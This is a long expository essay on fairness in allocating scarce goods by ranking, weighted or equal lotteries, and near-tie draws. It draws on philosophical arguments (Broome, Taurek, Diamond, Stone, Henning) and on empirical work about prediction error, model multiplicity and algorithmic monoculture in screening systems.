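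But a threshold added to rescue the weighted lottery excludes the hundred patients, whose claims are real if weak, just as the ranking rule would. Their exclusion must be either fair, or unfair but worth it, and a defender of ranking can ask why the same isn't true of Cleo's. The threshold also brings back a jump in people's chances. Steeper weights avoid the jump but help the strongest claimant less. If the clinic squares the claims, the patient with the claim of 10 holds 100 of the 200 tickets, so she still has only an even chance.

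### The strongest claim and the greatest benefit

The strongest claimant may not be the person who would benefit most, because a claim can rest on something other than benefit. Suppose the clinic's scores of 5, 3 and 2 measure need, and that Ada's illness is so advanced that the appointment would bring her only two months of good health, while Ben would gain six and Cleo four. If the clinic ranks by need, it treats Ada and gains two months. The weighted lottery gains 3.6 months on average and the equal lottery 4, so both produce more benefit than ranking by need. A clinic that maximized benefit would treat Ben and gain six.

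The expected-value argument still holds here, because no lottery has an expected benefit of more than six months of health. But it supports treating Ben, and it counts more heavily against ranking by need than against either lottery. Anyone using it to favour the strongest claimant must either define claim strength as expected benefit or measure the loss in unsatisfied claims instead of months of health.

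The two aims can diverge further when bystanders also benefit. Segal discusses a case of Frances Kamm's in which a runaway trolley will kill one person on the left track or one on the right, and sending it right will also destroy some flowers that many people enjoy. A planner who adds up benefits will always send it left. Kamm thinks the pleasure the flowers give is irrelevant to which of the two people should live. Segal rejects both answers and would make the trolley slightly more likely to go left. If ten other people would each lose a thousandth of their welfare without the flowers, the probability of sending it left under his preferred formula is 0.504. A clinic faces the same question whenever treating one patient sooner would also please his employer.

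### Six arguments for lotteries, and the replies

Fumagalli groups the arguments for allocating life-saving resources by lottery into six types and argues that each justifies lotteries in fewer cases than its defenders think.

One argument for lotteries is that they save the time and money needed to assess everyone. Elster (1987), in *Taming Chance*, thought the differences between candidates were often too small to justify the effort of discovering them. Fumagalli replies that when lives depend on the answer, it is usually worth finding out. His reply depends on the stakes, and for a routine appointment a more careful assessment might well take more effort than it was worth. But a lottery saves little effort for an agent that has already scored everyone, because software can sort a list as easily as it can draw from one. Fumagalli also argues that a lottery doesn't relieve staff of responsibility,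 since whoever leaves a life to chance has decided to do so.

Even people who dislike lotteries tend to accept them as tie-breakers, but Fumagalli points out that exact ties almost never occur and can be broken in other ways, such as just picking someone. Peter Stone's defence of lotteries relies on approximate ties. He argues that when claims are very similar, an assessor may be more likely to rank equal claims differently by mistake than to rank unequal ones correctly. Fumagalli accepts that this happens but complains that nobody has said how much screening should come before the draw. The complaint is fair, because in the clinic's near-tie lottery, widening the margin from one point to two raised Ben's chance from zero to a half.

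Some philosophers hold that if people with equal claims can't have equal shares of a good, justice demands that they have equal chances of getting it. Fumagalli answers that a chance of a kidney is not a benefit in addition to the kidney, and that treating it as one would be double counting. Derek Parfit conceded that a chance isn't itself a benefit but thought we should not ignore it, which leaves the argument defensible where claims are equal. But the argument doesn't support weighted lotteries, which deliberately give people unequal chances.

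Fumagalli replies to Broome's argument from fairness that denying someone a 49 per cent chance is unfair only if fairness entitled him to it, which is the point in dispute. The philosopher Thomas Rowe has argued that any change in the strength of a claim warrants a change of similar size in what fairness requires. Fumagalli doubts this, and adds that even if it were true, the change need not be in anyone's chances. He doesn't say what else might change, but one possibility is that someone who loses narrowly is owed more compensation, or higher priority for the next slot, than someone whose claim was much weaker. Fumagalli's own view, that fairness requires giving the good directly to the person with the strongest claim, is just as much an assumption, so a good deal depends on who bears the burden of proof, which he places on those who want lotteries.

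Claims can also seem too different in kind to weigh precisely. Fumagalli replies that comparing them can be difficult but still possible, and that doctors regularly judge one patient's need to be greater than another's without measuring either. If claims could not be compared, it seems that nobody could set the weights for a weighted lottery either, though this is no objection to an equal lottery, which needs no weights. Stone suspects that people who insist on ranking are overconfident about what reasoning can settle. Fumagalli thinks an assessor needs to consider only the main reasons, and that critics must show that the omitted reasons would reverse the ranking.

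Knowing only the order of the claims is a problem for maximizers too. A clinic with only a ranking knows that a draw loses something on average, but not whether the loss is 2 per cent or 80. Anyone who rejects weighted lotteries because they lose too much therefore needs much the same numbers as someone running one.

The last argument concerns discrimination. A lottery, as Robert Goodin put it, is incapable of playing favourites. Fumagalli answers that the people who set the weights or decide when to hold a draw can be biased. In his view, ranking by capacity to benefit may disadvantage older patients without being unjust, and a hospital can hide race and wealth from whoever does the ranking. He adds that planners can adjust a ranking or a set of weights to correct for past disadvantage, which an equal lottery cannot do. But the bioethicist Diego Silva, writing about ventilators in 2020,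 argued that social inequality affects people's health. If so, a purely clinical score can reflect that inequality even when the assessor knows nothing about a patient's background. A weighted lottery doesn't remove such a bias, but it can limit its effect. If a biased score lowered Ada from 5 to 2.9, the ranking rule would give her slot to Ben, while the weighted lottery would cut her chance from 50 to 37 per cent.

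### Harsanyi's theorem and Diamond's coin

The same dispute arose in economics. In 1955 John Harsanyi assumed that both individuals' and society's preferences between risky options satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. He also assumed that society is indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is. He concluded that social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, which are numbers measuring how good an option is for each person. A clinic that followed him would maximize this sum and would see no value in drawing lots for its own sake.

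Peter Diamond objected in 1967 with a case of two identical people, A and B, and one indivisible good. The government can give the good to A or toss a coin.

| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | A gets it | B gets it |
| Give it to A | A gets it | A gets it |

The outcome is equally good whether A or B gets the good, so giving it to A outright and tossing a coin for it do equally well whichever way the coin lands. By the principle that Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) call State Dominance in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, the two policies must then be equally good overall. Harsanyi's axioms imply this principle. Diamond thought the coin toss was plainly better, because it gives B a fair chance.

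A maximizer can easily accept the objection in Diamond's case, since a coin toss between people with equal claims loses no benefit. But if the toss has any value there, Broome's point about nearly equal claims applies, and a toss should still be worth holding when A's claim is very slightly stronger. How much stronger A's claim can be before the toss is no longer worth holding depends on how valuable the toss is, which Diamond's example doesn't show.

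Broome has suggested that a planner can keep the axioms and still prefer the toss by counting losing after a fair draw as a different and better outcome than losing without one. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this but say that it leaves open exactly how to redescribe the outcomes, and whether one can do it without contradiction. If it works, fairness becomes one more good in the sum. The clinic's weighted draw yields 1.2 fewer months of expected health than giving Ada the slot, so a maximizer who valued the draw's fairness at more than 1.2 months should hold it.

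Harsanyi (1975), in *Nonlinear social welfare functions*, replied to Diamond that nature already holds a lottery, since accidents of birth and later life distribute illness and talent at random. He asked why a bureaucrat's lottery should be any fairer. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, agree that shuffling genes again after nature has distributed them would add no fairness, because they think people no longer have equal claims to the best genes. But where society still regards two people's claims as equal, they see a reason to hold a lottery. They also imagine that surgeons could swap organs between people without cost or risk. A society that cared only about total utility would be indifferent between leaving an organ failure with the person who had it and transferring it to a randomly chosen healthy person, which few people would accept.

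Another objection to Diamond is that the tossing would never stop. Once A has won, the government seems to face the original choice again, and if a toss was better than giving A the good before, it should be better now. Epstein and Segal answer that the situation has changed because B has now had a fair chance. In their example, two people share an indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to either of them, and two units of money. A person's first unit of money is worth 2 and the second is worth 1. Society ranks plans by the product of the two people's expected utilities, which favors even outcomes. The best plan is to toss for the health and give each person one unit of money, so that each has an expected utility of 7. After the toss, the winner would have 12 and the loser 2, with a product of 24. Giving the loser both units of money would make it 10 and 3, with a product of 30, so a planner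 who had forgotten the toss would switch to that split. Yet if that had been the policy from the start, each person's expected utility would have been only 6.5. Epstein and Segal keep the original plan in place by having the planner adjust each person's weight for the chances they had before the toss, so an agent that values chances has to remember them.

People may also dislike exposure to risk, a drawback that the months of health in the clinic example don't reflect. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine patients for whom a half chance of a kidney is worth only a quarter as much as the kidney. Two half chances then add up to half the value of giving either patient the kidney outright. They show that if everyone has the same attitude to risk and society respects what is better for each person beforehand, a toss between equals is better exactly when society dislikes inequality more than individuals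 dislike risk. They prefer a theory on which chances can have value of their own, which makes Diamond's judgement easier to accommodate.

### Maximizing something other than the total

A planner can also maximize and still choose a lottery if she changes what she maximizes. In Segal's version, she maximizes the sum of the square roots of people's expected benefits. Square roots grow more slowly as numbers get larger, so raising someone's expected benefit from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the total, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.24. This makes it worthwhile to give some of Ada's chance to Cleo.

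We can calculate how much chance to move. For a person with claim *c* and chance *p*, the value of a small extra chance is proportional to the square root of *c*/*p*. At the best allocation this value must be the same for everyone, since otherwise the planner could do better by shifting some chance from one person to another. So *c*/*p* must also be the same for everyone, which makes chances proportional to claims. If society multiplies the expected benefits instead, it maximizes 5*p* × 3*q* × 2*r* = 30*pqr*, where *p*, *q* and *r* are the three patients' chances. The claims affect only the constant 30, so the best chances are one third each.

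| Rule | Sum of expected benefits | Sum of their square roots | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking rule | 5 | 2.24 | 0 |
| Weighted lottery | 3.8 | 3.16 | 0.90 |
| Equal lottery | 3.33 | 3.11 | 1.11 |

Each column has a different winner. Segal notes that these measures belong to one family. If society raises each expected benefit to a power *a* between 0 and 1 before adding them up, the best number of tickets for each person is proportional to *c* raised to the power *a*/(1 − *a*). When *a* is a half, tickets are proportional to claims, and when it is two thirds, they are proportional to the squares of the claims. As *a* approaches 1, the draw turns into the ranking rule, and as it approaches 0, it turns into the equal lottery. A planner who cared only about the person with the lowest expected benefit would go past equal chances, giving Cleo a 48 per cent chance and Ada 19 per cent, so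 that all three had the same expected benefit.

Segal prefers square roots to products, partly because of a case with 1,001 islands. One island has 1,000 people on it, each of the others has one, and a boat with 1,000 seats can visit only one island. Maximizing the product sends the boat to the crowded island only half the time, and the rest of the time it picks up one person. Maximizing the sum of square roots sends it to the crowded island 1,000 times in 1,001. Using square roots helps a large group of people who share a fate, but the patient with a claim of 10 against a hundred claims of 1 is one person with a lot at stake, so her chance stays at 9 per cent.

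Segal proves that only the square-root measure always yields proportional chances, but he derived the measure by working backwards from Broome's rule, so it can't independently support that rule. It does make one consequence of the rule easier to see. Suppose a medicine has a 1/2 chance of saving one patient and a 1/4 chance of saving another. Proportional chances of getting it are 2/3 and 1/3, so their chances of survival are 1/3 and 1/12. The first patient is twice as likely to respond to the medicine but four times as likely to live, because being more likely to respond also makes him more likely to receive it. Segal accepts this result, but someone who favours lotteries out of concern for the worse-off patient may not.

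## Equal chances, and lotteries only among near-equals

Someone who likes lotteries but distrusts weights has two alternatives. The clinic could give Ada, Ben and Cleo the same chance, or it could rank their claims and draw lots only if the strongest are too close to separate.

### Taurek's coin

The best-known argument for equal chances comes from Taurek's *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). Taurek imagines having a supply of a life-saving drug. One of six dying people needs all of it, and each of the other five needs only a fifth. Most people would save the five, but Taurek would toss a coin to give each of the six an even chance of living.

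Taurek supposes that the one person is David, whom he knows and likes, and thinks he may give David the drug. He argues that liking someone is too slight a reason to override a duty to save five strangers, so if he may save David, he never had that duty. He also asks for whom five deaths would be worse than one, since no one stands to lose more than one life. Because he sees no reason to prefer saving either the one or the five, he thinks flipping a coin best expresses equal concern for everyone.

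The argument about David doesn't apply well to a clinic, because its staff aren't allowed to favour their friends. Taurek can't have thought the coin toss was obligatory, because he would let a rescuer save David without one. He wrote only that he himself would toss a coin, though many philosophers have read him as requiring it.

One can also accept a coin toss while holding that numbers matter. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* defends tossing a coin to decide whether to save a group of 1,000,000 people or a group of 1,000,001, because the moral value of the toss may outweigh the value of saving one more person. It rejects the toss when the difference in size is larger.

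### Equal chances of what?

Ada, Ben and Cleo do not all stand to lose the same thing, as Taurek's six people do, so giving them equal chances takes a further argument. Saunders (2018), in *Equality in the Allocation of Scarce Vaccines*, examines two proposals for distributing vaccines in a pandemic. Hugh McLachlan argues that the state must treat citizens impartially and so give them equal chances of an effective dose, except for health workers who take risks at its request. Martin Peterson would instead equalise people's chances of survival by giving those in greater danger a better chance of the vaccine.

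Peterson's equality therefore requires a weighted lottery. Suppose one patient has a 40 per cent chance of surviving without a medicine, another has an 80 per cent chance, and the medicine always works. A coin toss would give them survival chances of 70 and 90 per cent. To equalise these, a hospital has to give the first patient a 75 per cent chance of the medicine and the second a 25 per cent chance, so that each has an 85 per cent chance of surviving. With two patients, Broome's proportional rule would assign the same chances of getting the medicine if the strength of a claim were the risk of dying without treatment.

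Equal treatment is ambiguous even when everyone faces the same danger. In Saunders's example, Alpha needs 100 ml of vaccine, Beta and Gamma need 50 ml each, and only 100 ml is available. If officials draw one of the three names, Alpha's chance is 1/3, but Beta and Gamma each have 2/3, because a win for either leaves enough for the other. If Beta and Gamma share a ticket, everyone's chance is 1/2. If officials instead draw separately for each 50 ml dose among those still in need, Alpha must win both draws, so Alpha's chance is 1/9, while Beta and Gamma each have 11/18. All three procedures treat people equally in some respect.

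Strict equality can also leave everyone worse off. Saunders imagines a worker whose vaccination would speed up vaccine production enough to raise everyone's chance of survival. The worker has no stronger claim than anyone else, but an equal lottery would give everyone a lower chance of survival than vaccinating the worker first. An agent told to be impartial would still need to know what to equalise and whether it may depart from equality when everyone gains.

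### Keeping bad reasons out

Jon Elster gave three reasons for holding lotteries: reasoning may not settle the question, a draw is fair, and it can improve people's incentives. In *Three Arguments for Lotteries*, Peter Stone (2010) argues that all three depend on what he calls the sanitizing effect. A draw makes no use of reasons, so bad reasons cannot influence the result.

*Lotteries and Immigration* (Al Hashmi, 2022) illustrates this with a mother who must give an heirloom to one of her children. They all want it equally, but she knows she tends to favour her sons. Drawing lots keeps that bias out of her choice. But if one daughter had a much better claim, drawing lots would still give her only the same chance as the others.

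Stone's argument therefore supports equal chances only when no good reason remains to favor one person over another. A lottery held while such a reason remains would discard it along with the bad ones, and once none remains, nothing can justify giving one person more tickets than another. Weights would also let bias back in. If the mother gave out tickets according to how well she thought each child would look after the heirloom, her sons might well get more of them.

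*The Luck of the Draw*, a review of Stone's 2011 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports that his theory of justice requires satisfying claims in order of strength, so Ada would get the appointment. Stone's practical advice in The Irish Times' *Unthinkable* is looser. He recommends a lottery once people worry more about letting bad reasons in than about keeping good ones out, and he doubts that a college applicant with 415 points is much worse than one with 420. This advice could justify an equal draw even among unequal claims if the scoring were biased enough, but a clinic relying on it would need evidence of how biased its scores are.

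Al Hashmi thinks the strict version rarely applies, because claims are rarely equal. Even among students who need the same visa, some come from countries with few universities, while others have plenty of alternatives. Al Hashmi allows that an equal draw among unequal claims can be fair when little is at stake, as when one child is fonder of the heirloom than the others. But a draw would be wrong if the children all needed a pill for discomfort and one of them would also be paralysed without it. The stakes of many clinic appointments are somewhere between those of these two cases.

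### Is anyone owed a draw?

Even when two claims are exactly equal, it is hard to say why anyone must hold a lottery instead of just picking someone. In *From Choice to Chance?* (2015), Henning considers three possible reasons and rejects them all, though he accepts that lotteries can be quick and can spare people a painful choice.

Henning first considers the idea that a chance partly satisfies a claim. Suppose several hungry people need the same can of food. If someone hands out can openers before deciding who gets the can, everyone has reason to take an opener. It doesn't follow that the losers are better off for having one, or that they should prefer this procedure to one in which the opener comes with the can. He thinks a chance, like an opener, matters because it might lead to the good, and is worth nothing once the draw is lost.

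The second possible reason, from Stone, is that a lottery keeps the decision impartial. Henning replies that other procedures do this too. A rescuer could roll a 365-sided die to choose a date and save whoever has the next birthday. If A's birthday falls a week before B's, A wins on 358 of the 365 dates, a 98 per cent chance. Yet a rescuer who didn't know the birthdays could not have favoured anyone. So someone who cares only about avoiding bias doesn't need to give people equal chances. Henning concludes that a rescuer may simply pick.

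A defender of lotteries might answer that people can't trust themselves to pick without prejudice, but Henning points out that prejudice can also affect how they compare the claims in the first place. A sexist official may never recognise a woman's claim as equal to a man's, and so may never see a tie that calls for a lottery. If the official's bias is serious enough to rule out picking, it also casts doubt on every judgement that led to the tie.

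The third possible reason is consent. When two people with equal claims to a car agree to toss a coin for it, the loser gives up his claim. Henning doubts that this helps two castaways, who have agreed to nothing. If they would accept a coin toss only because they feared that the rescuer would otherwise treat them worse, they would be consenting under duress. A clinic is better placed than the rescuer because it can publish its rule before anyone falls ill, but patients with nowhere else to go have not freely agreed to the rule either.

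Henning prefers quotas for institutions. Suppose a hospital often has to choose between a man and a woman with equal claims. If it tosses a coin each time, there is an 11 per cent chance that one sex will win at least eight of the first ten cases. It could instead toss once to decide which sex goes first, then alternate. Everyone would still have an even chance, and the totals would stay balanced. Henning argues that once the totals are balanced, the toss adds nothing to impartiality, so the hospital might as well let staff pick within a quota.

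But a quota balances only the groups that somebody has thought to list, and Henning's example assumes that people differ only in sex. Suppose the clinic's software breaks ties alphabetically. Ada would beat Ben every time, and a quota for men and women wouldn't help women whose names come late in the alphabet. Saunders (2008), in *The Equality of Lotteries*, holds that even a biased coin can be fair if nobody knows which way it is biased. Alphabetical order fails that test, because anyone can see whom it favours. A fresh draw for each tie protects people from patterns that nobody has noticed. That is a strong practical reason for software to use one, even if Henning is right that a lone rescuer owes nobody a draw.

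### Drawing lots among similar patients

Exact ties are rare, but Broome also favoured lotteries between roughly equal claims, and a near-tie lottery turns that idea into a rule.

The most influential medical version appears in *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19* (Emanuel, Persad, Upshur and colleagues, 2020), published at the start of the pandemic. The paper puts maximizing benefit first, understood as saving the most lives and then the most years of life. Among patients with similar prognoses, it recommends random selection, such as a lottery, over first come, first served.

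Most of their reasons are objections to queueing. They argued that a queue would favour people who live near a hospital and penalise those who fell ill later, perhaps because they had followed public health advice. They also argued that queues for medicines or vaccines would encourage crowding and even violence. They thought waiting lists make more sense for kidneys, because the shortage is permanent and patients can survive for a time without a transplant.

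Only one of their reasons counts against ranking patients more finely. They thought doctors with little time and limited information should draw lots instead of trying to separate patients with similar prognoses. Software largely removes the time pressure because it can calculate a score to two decimal places at once, but the information is still limited, so the second decimal place may mean nothing. The recommendation doesn't specify how similar two prognoses must be, so a hospital that adopts it has to set the margin itself.

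### The edge of the band

Any margin has the same problem. Suppose patients A, B and C score 70, 68 and 66, and the clinic treats scores within three points as too close to separate. A is close to B, and B is close to C, but A is four points above C. Closeness is not transitive, so the clinic can't sort everyone into groups whose members are all close to one another and to nobody outside the group.

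If the clinic measures the margin from the top score, A and B each have a 1/2 chance and C has none, although C's score is as close to B's as B's is to A's. If C scored one point higher, at 67, all three would enter the lottery with a 1/3 chance each.

Fixed bands don't solve the problem, because close scores can still fall in different bands. With bands of 65 to 69 and 70 to 74, A wins and B loses by two points, while patients on 65 and 69 would count as tied. The clinic could instead enter in the lottery everyone linked to the top score by a chain of close scores. That would include A, B and C, but also patients on 64, 62 and 60, and a long enough chain would replace the ranking with an equal lottery.

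| Rule | A (70) | B (68) | C (66) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal draw within three points of the top | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Equal draw within fixed five-point bands | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal draw along a chain of close scores | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Chances in proportion to scores | 0.343 | 0.333 | 0.324 |
| Tickets that taper to zero six points below the top | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

A weighted lottery has no cutoff. If C's score rises from 66 to 67, C's chance rises by about a third of a percentage point. But people with far weaker claims can win. Suppose a fourth patient, with a score of 20, applies. Under proportional chances this patient would win about 9 per cent of the time, and the average score of the winner would be 63.75. Under the near-tie lottery the average would be 69, and no winner could score more than three points below the best. If scores measure benefit, that is a strong argument for accepting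 the near-tie lottery's cutoff.

The size of the jump also depends on how many people are in the band. If fifty patients are in the draw, the person just below the edge misses out on a chance of about 2 per cent. If two leading candidates are in the draw for one specialist appointment, the person just below the edge may miss out on a one-in-three chance.

The taper in the last row of the table avoids the jump without giving very weak claims a real chance. Each patient gets six tickets minus one for every point behind the leader, so A has six, B has four and C has two. Someone six points behind has none, and someone slightly closer has almost none. The clinic still has to choose where the tickets run out, but a small mistake in that choice no longer decides whether someone has a real chance. The tickets depend only on gaps between scores, so adding ten points to everyone's score would leave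 these chances unchanged but would shift proportional chances. However, the taper is still a weighted lottery, and it treats a two-point gap as meaningful. If the clinic can't tell 70 from 68, it has no good reason to give A more tickets than B.

### Reserved shares

A clinic with several appointments can help a particular group by reserving some for that group and opening the rest to everyone. Pathak, Sönmez, Ünver and colleagues (2020) developed this approach for pandemic rationing in *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments*. They objected to points systems that put different values, such as saving lives and rewarding service, on a single scale and use the same ranking for every unit. With reserved shares, officials can rank patients by prognosis for some units, give health workers priority for others, and hold a lottery for the rest.

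Suppose ten patients from a poorly served district and thirty others want a clinic's ten appointments. An equal lottery gives everyone a 25 per cent chance. Now suppose the clinic reserves four appointments for the district. If it fills those first, the remaining six district patients join the thirty others in a draw for the other six appointments. The district then gets five appointments on average, which gives its patients a 50 per cent chance each and everyone else about 17 per cent. If the clinic fills the open appointments first, the district's average rises to 5.5, and the chances become 55 and 15 per cent. Pathak and colleagues show that the order matters because reserved places, when filled first, can go to people who would have won an open place anyway.

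The clinic could get a similar average with weights. If each district patient held four tickets and everyone else held one, district patients would win about five of the ten appointments. But in some weeks they would win three or fewer, whereas the reserve guarantees at least four. A reserve also lets the clinic set the district's number of appointments directly, instead of working out how many tickets would produce it.

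The reserve also creates a sharp cutoff at the district boundary. Two neighbours with the same illness could have chances of 50 and 17 per cent because they live on opposite sides of a street. Weights based on district would create the same cutoff, but weights based on a patient's actual difficulty in getting care could vary gradually from one person to the next.

If the clinic has only one appointment, it can't divide the supply. It could draw lots to decide whether to reserve the appointment for district patients, with a 40 per cent chance of reserving it. Each district patient would then have a 5.5 per cent chance of getting the appointment and each other patient a 1.5 per cent chance. This is a weighted lottery in which each district patient holds eleven tickets and each other patient holds three.

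## Uncertain scores and shared models: does prediction error call for chance?

A clinic can't observe the true strength of a patient's claim, so it relies on a score, usually from a model that compares the patient with earlier patients, and the score can be wrong. Jain and colleagues think this gives an agent a reason to draw lots, in addition to Broome's idea that a chance at the good partly satisfies a claim. They first consider errors about one person, then what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same model.

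### How a prediction can misjudge a claim

A model may lack the facts that matter. In a census dataset often used to predict income, the recorded features of 95 per cent of people fit both high and low earners, so no model can reliably separate them. A model may also have been trained on too few people like the patient, so removing one person from its training data can change the prediction. Even with good data, several models can be about equally accurate overall and still give different predictions for the same person, which researchers call model multiplicity. If one model puts Ben above the cut-off and another puts him below it, Jain and colleagues think it unfair to let his chances depend on which one the clinic happened to choose.

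Their formal standard, which they name after Broome, is weaker than his proportional formula. It requires only that a stronger claim get a higher chance and that nobody with a claim get a chance of zero. The ranking rule fails this standard, and so does an equal lottery, which ignores differences in strength. With claims of 5, 3 and 2, chances of 50, 30 and 20 per cent pass, but so do chances of 98, 1.5 and 0.5 per cent. An agent could therefore meet the standard while almost always choosing the patient with the highest score. If it has only estimates, it can't be sure of meeting the standard, because an error may give the weaker claim the higher score.

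### Refused by every decider

The systemic exclusion rate is the share of people whom every decider refuses. Suppose twenty patients apply to three clinics, each with four places on a rehabilitation course. If all three clinics rank patients with the same model, they choose the same four people and refuse the other sixteen, so the rate is 80 per cent. If each clinic holds its own equal lottery, a patient's chance of missing out at all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent.

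Now suppose each clinic gives two places to the top two patients and draws lots for the other two among the next four. The top two always get in and the bottom fourteen never do. Each of the four in the draw has a 1/8 chance of missing out at every clinic, so the expected rate is 14.5/20, or 72.5 per cent.

| How each clinic chooses | Refused by all, if patients can hold several places | Refused by all, if each patient keeps one place and clinics refill the rest |
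|---|---|---|
| Same ranking | 80% | 40% |
| Two places by rank, two by lot | 72.5% | 40% |
| Separate equal lotteries | 51% | 40% |

The draws have to be separate. If one supplier's agent drew once and sent the result to all three clinics, the rate would stay at 80 per cent.

The last column is the basis of an objection in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan 2026). When the number of jobs is fixed and nobody can hold two, a shared ranking leaves the same number of people without a job as separate rankings do, because the second firm can hire the first firm's runner-up. Using different models doesn't protect everyone either, since a person whom every model ranks second can end up without a job if each model ranks a different person first.

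This is a good reply when the scarce good is a single appointment, which nobody needs twice. It is less convincing when a model only decides whose application a human will read, since one person can pass many of these screens while another fails them all. Hedden and Raghavan answer that passing a screen is worth little to someone who still doesn't get the job. Passing may be worth more in triage, because a clinician who reads the request can correct the score.

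The best field evidence comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million applications that one company, pymetrics, screened for 156 employers. Applicants play online games, and a model for each position recommends them or doesn't. Of those who applied for four positions, 10 per cent got no recommendation, and of those who applied for ten, 4 per cent got none. The models rejected about 42 per cent of applications on average, so if they had decided independently and every position had been equally selective, only about 3 per cent of those who applied for four positions and 0.02 per cent of those who applied for ten would have got no recommendation.

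Some of that excess may not be error. The models reuse an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, and someone unsuited to one job may be unsuited to similar ones. Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to large American firms, but its designers had made the applications about equally appealing, which left employers less to agree on. The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the pymetrics models, and every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. But people applying for a plausible range of jobs would need about 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the models were independent.

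Language models may produce a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated firms that screen applicants with these models and found somewhat more systemic exclusion when every firm used the same company's models, or the latest ones, than when firms picked models at random. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) adds that the models share demographic biases, so some groups of job applicants are excluded at higher rates than others.

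### Drawing around the cut-off

Jain and colleagues also propose a partial lottery, which gives some places to the people with the highest scores and fills the rest by a weighted draw among those near the cut-off. This keeps very strong and very weak claims out of the draw. In their simulations with more than two deciders, one version reduced expected benefit by 2 per cent and systemic exclusion by over 20 per cent.

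They tested it on Swiss records of 78,294 unemployed people, imagining a support programme with room for one in four. The aim was to select people who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. Selecting the highest scorers gave a precision of 63.3 per cent, the share of those selected who did stay out of work that long. An equal lottery would have given about 44 per cent, the share among everyone in the records. The partial lottery filled half the places with the highest scorers and drew lots for the other half among people between the 62.5th and 87.5th percentiles. It lowered precision by only 0.8 points, because people near the cut-off had similar prospects.

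A second method uses a lottery where models disagree. Jain and colleagues retrained each type of model eleven times, each time on half of the training data. Anyone whom all eleven versions put in the top quarter got a place. A lottery filled the remaining places, with each person weighted by the share of versions that put them in the top quarter. The table compares this method with a lottery around the cut-off that had the same numbers of places and entrants.

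| Type of model | Share of places drawn by lot | Precision, highest scores | Precision, draw by disagreement | Precision, draw around the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 62.8% |
| Random forest | 32% | 64.3% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Decision tree | 74% | 62.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% |

Drawing by disagreement lost less precision every time. But the decision trees were so unstable that this method allocated three quarters of the places by lottery. The amount of chance depended on the quality of the model, so a clinic that bought a worse one would allocate more by chance even if its patients' claims were the same. Precision measures who stayed unemployed, not who would have gained from the programme, so a small loss of precision doesn't guarantee a small loss of benefit.

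Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed up those 2024 results in *Allocation Multiplicity*, asking whether deciders could spread places just as well by using different models. They simulated a care programme with 250 places for every 1,000 patients, using data closely modelled on one American hospital's records. About 320 of every 1,000 patients qualified because they would have at least two chronic illnesses the next year. The researchers used four methods to produce many equally good models. Depending on the method, between 10 and 30 per cent of qualified patients got no place under any of the models. A single model would have missed about 31 per cent. The least effective method therefore gave almost none of those missed patients a place under at least one of the models, while the most effective did so for about two thirds of them.

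A draw for the last quarter of the places typically lowered precision by about one point, though by two in one setting. The follow-up concludes that this draw beat all four ways of varying the models on every measure of fairness, but its figures contain exceptions. When 55 per cent of patients qualified, for example, two models built on different features gave a patient the same result 92 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for two runs of the draw, so varying the models spread the places slightly more widely.

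In a draw around a cut-off, as in a near-tie lottery, a small change in score can sharply change an applicant's chance. Several research funders use such draws, with equal chances, for grant proposals near the funding line. In *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) applied such designs to real reviews and found that changing one review by one point could move an applicant's chance by more than 0.3.

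They propose chances that rise in a straight line with the score. The agent multiplies each score by a slope, adds the same constant to each result, and then treats anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. It sets the constant so that the chances add up to the number of places. With two places, a slope of 2 and scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, the constant is −0.6 and the chances are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. If the second score rose to 0.5, the two middle chances would become 0.3 and 0.7. A steeper slope leaves less to chance. Like the tapering tickets for near-ties, this rule assumes that the size of the gaps between scores is meaningful.

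### What a maximizer does with an uncertain score

Suppose Ada and Ben are the only patients, their scores are 5 and 3, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. There is then a 76 per cent chance that Ada's claim is stronger. In *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021) start from the principle that if one person has at least as much merit as another with probability p, a fair rule should treat that person at least as well with probability at least p. Ada would therefore get the slot 76 per cent of the time and Ben 24 per cent. An agent can apply this rule by drawing one possible true claim for each patient from the distribution that the evidence supports, then giving the slot to the patient with the higher draw.

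A maximizer would give Ada the slot. That choice picks the person with the stronger claim 76 per cent of the time, while the draw does so 64 per cent of the time (0.76² + 0.24²). If the scores measure months of health, choosing Ada also yields 5 months on average, against about 4.5 for the draw. Singh and colleagues prove that sorting people by expected merit maximizes expected benefit, but they object that it is unfair.

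Their lottery also differs from Broome's because its odds depend on how accurate the scores are. If the clinic halved the errors in its scores, Ada's chance would rise to 92 per cent, and with perfect scores it would be 100 per cent. A lottery proportional to the two claims would give her 62.5 per cent in every case. A clinic that draws lots only because it is uncertain should therefore stop as its data improve.

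Their rule also ignores how much stronger one claim might be than another. If one patient is certain to gain one month and another has a 1 per cent chance of gaining 200 months, the second has twice the expected benefit but would get the slot only 1 per cent of the time. Singh and colleagues reply that anyone who finds this wrong should change the definition of merit.

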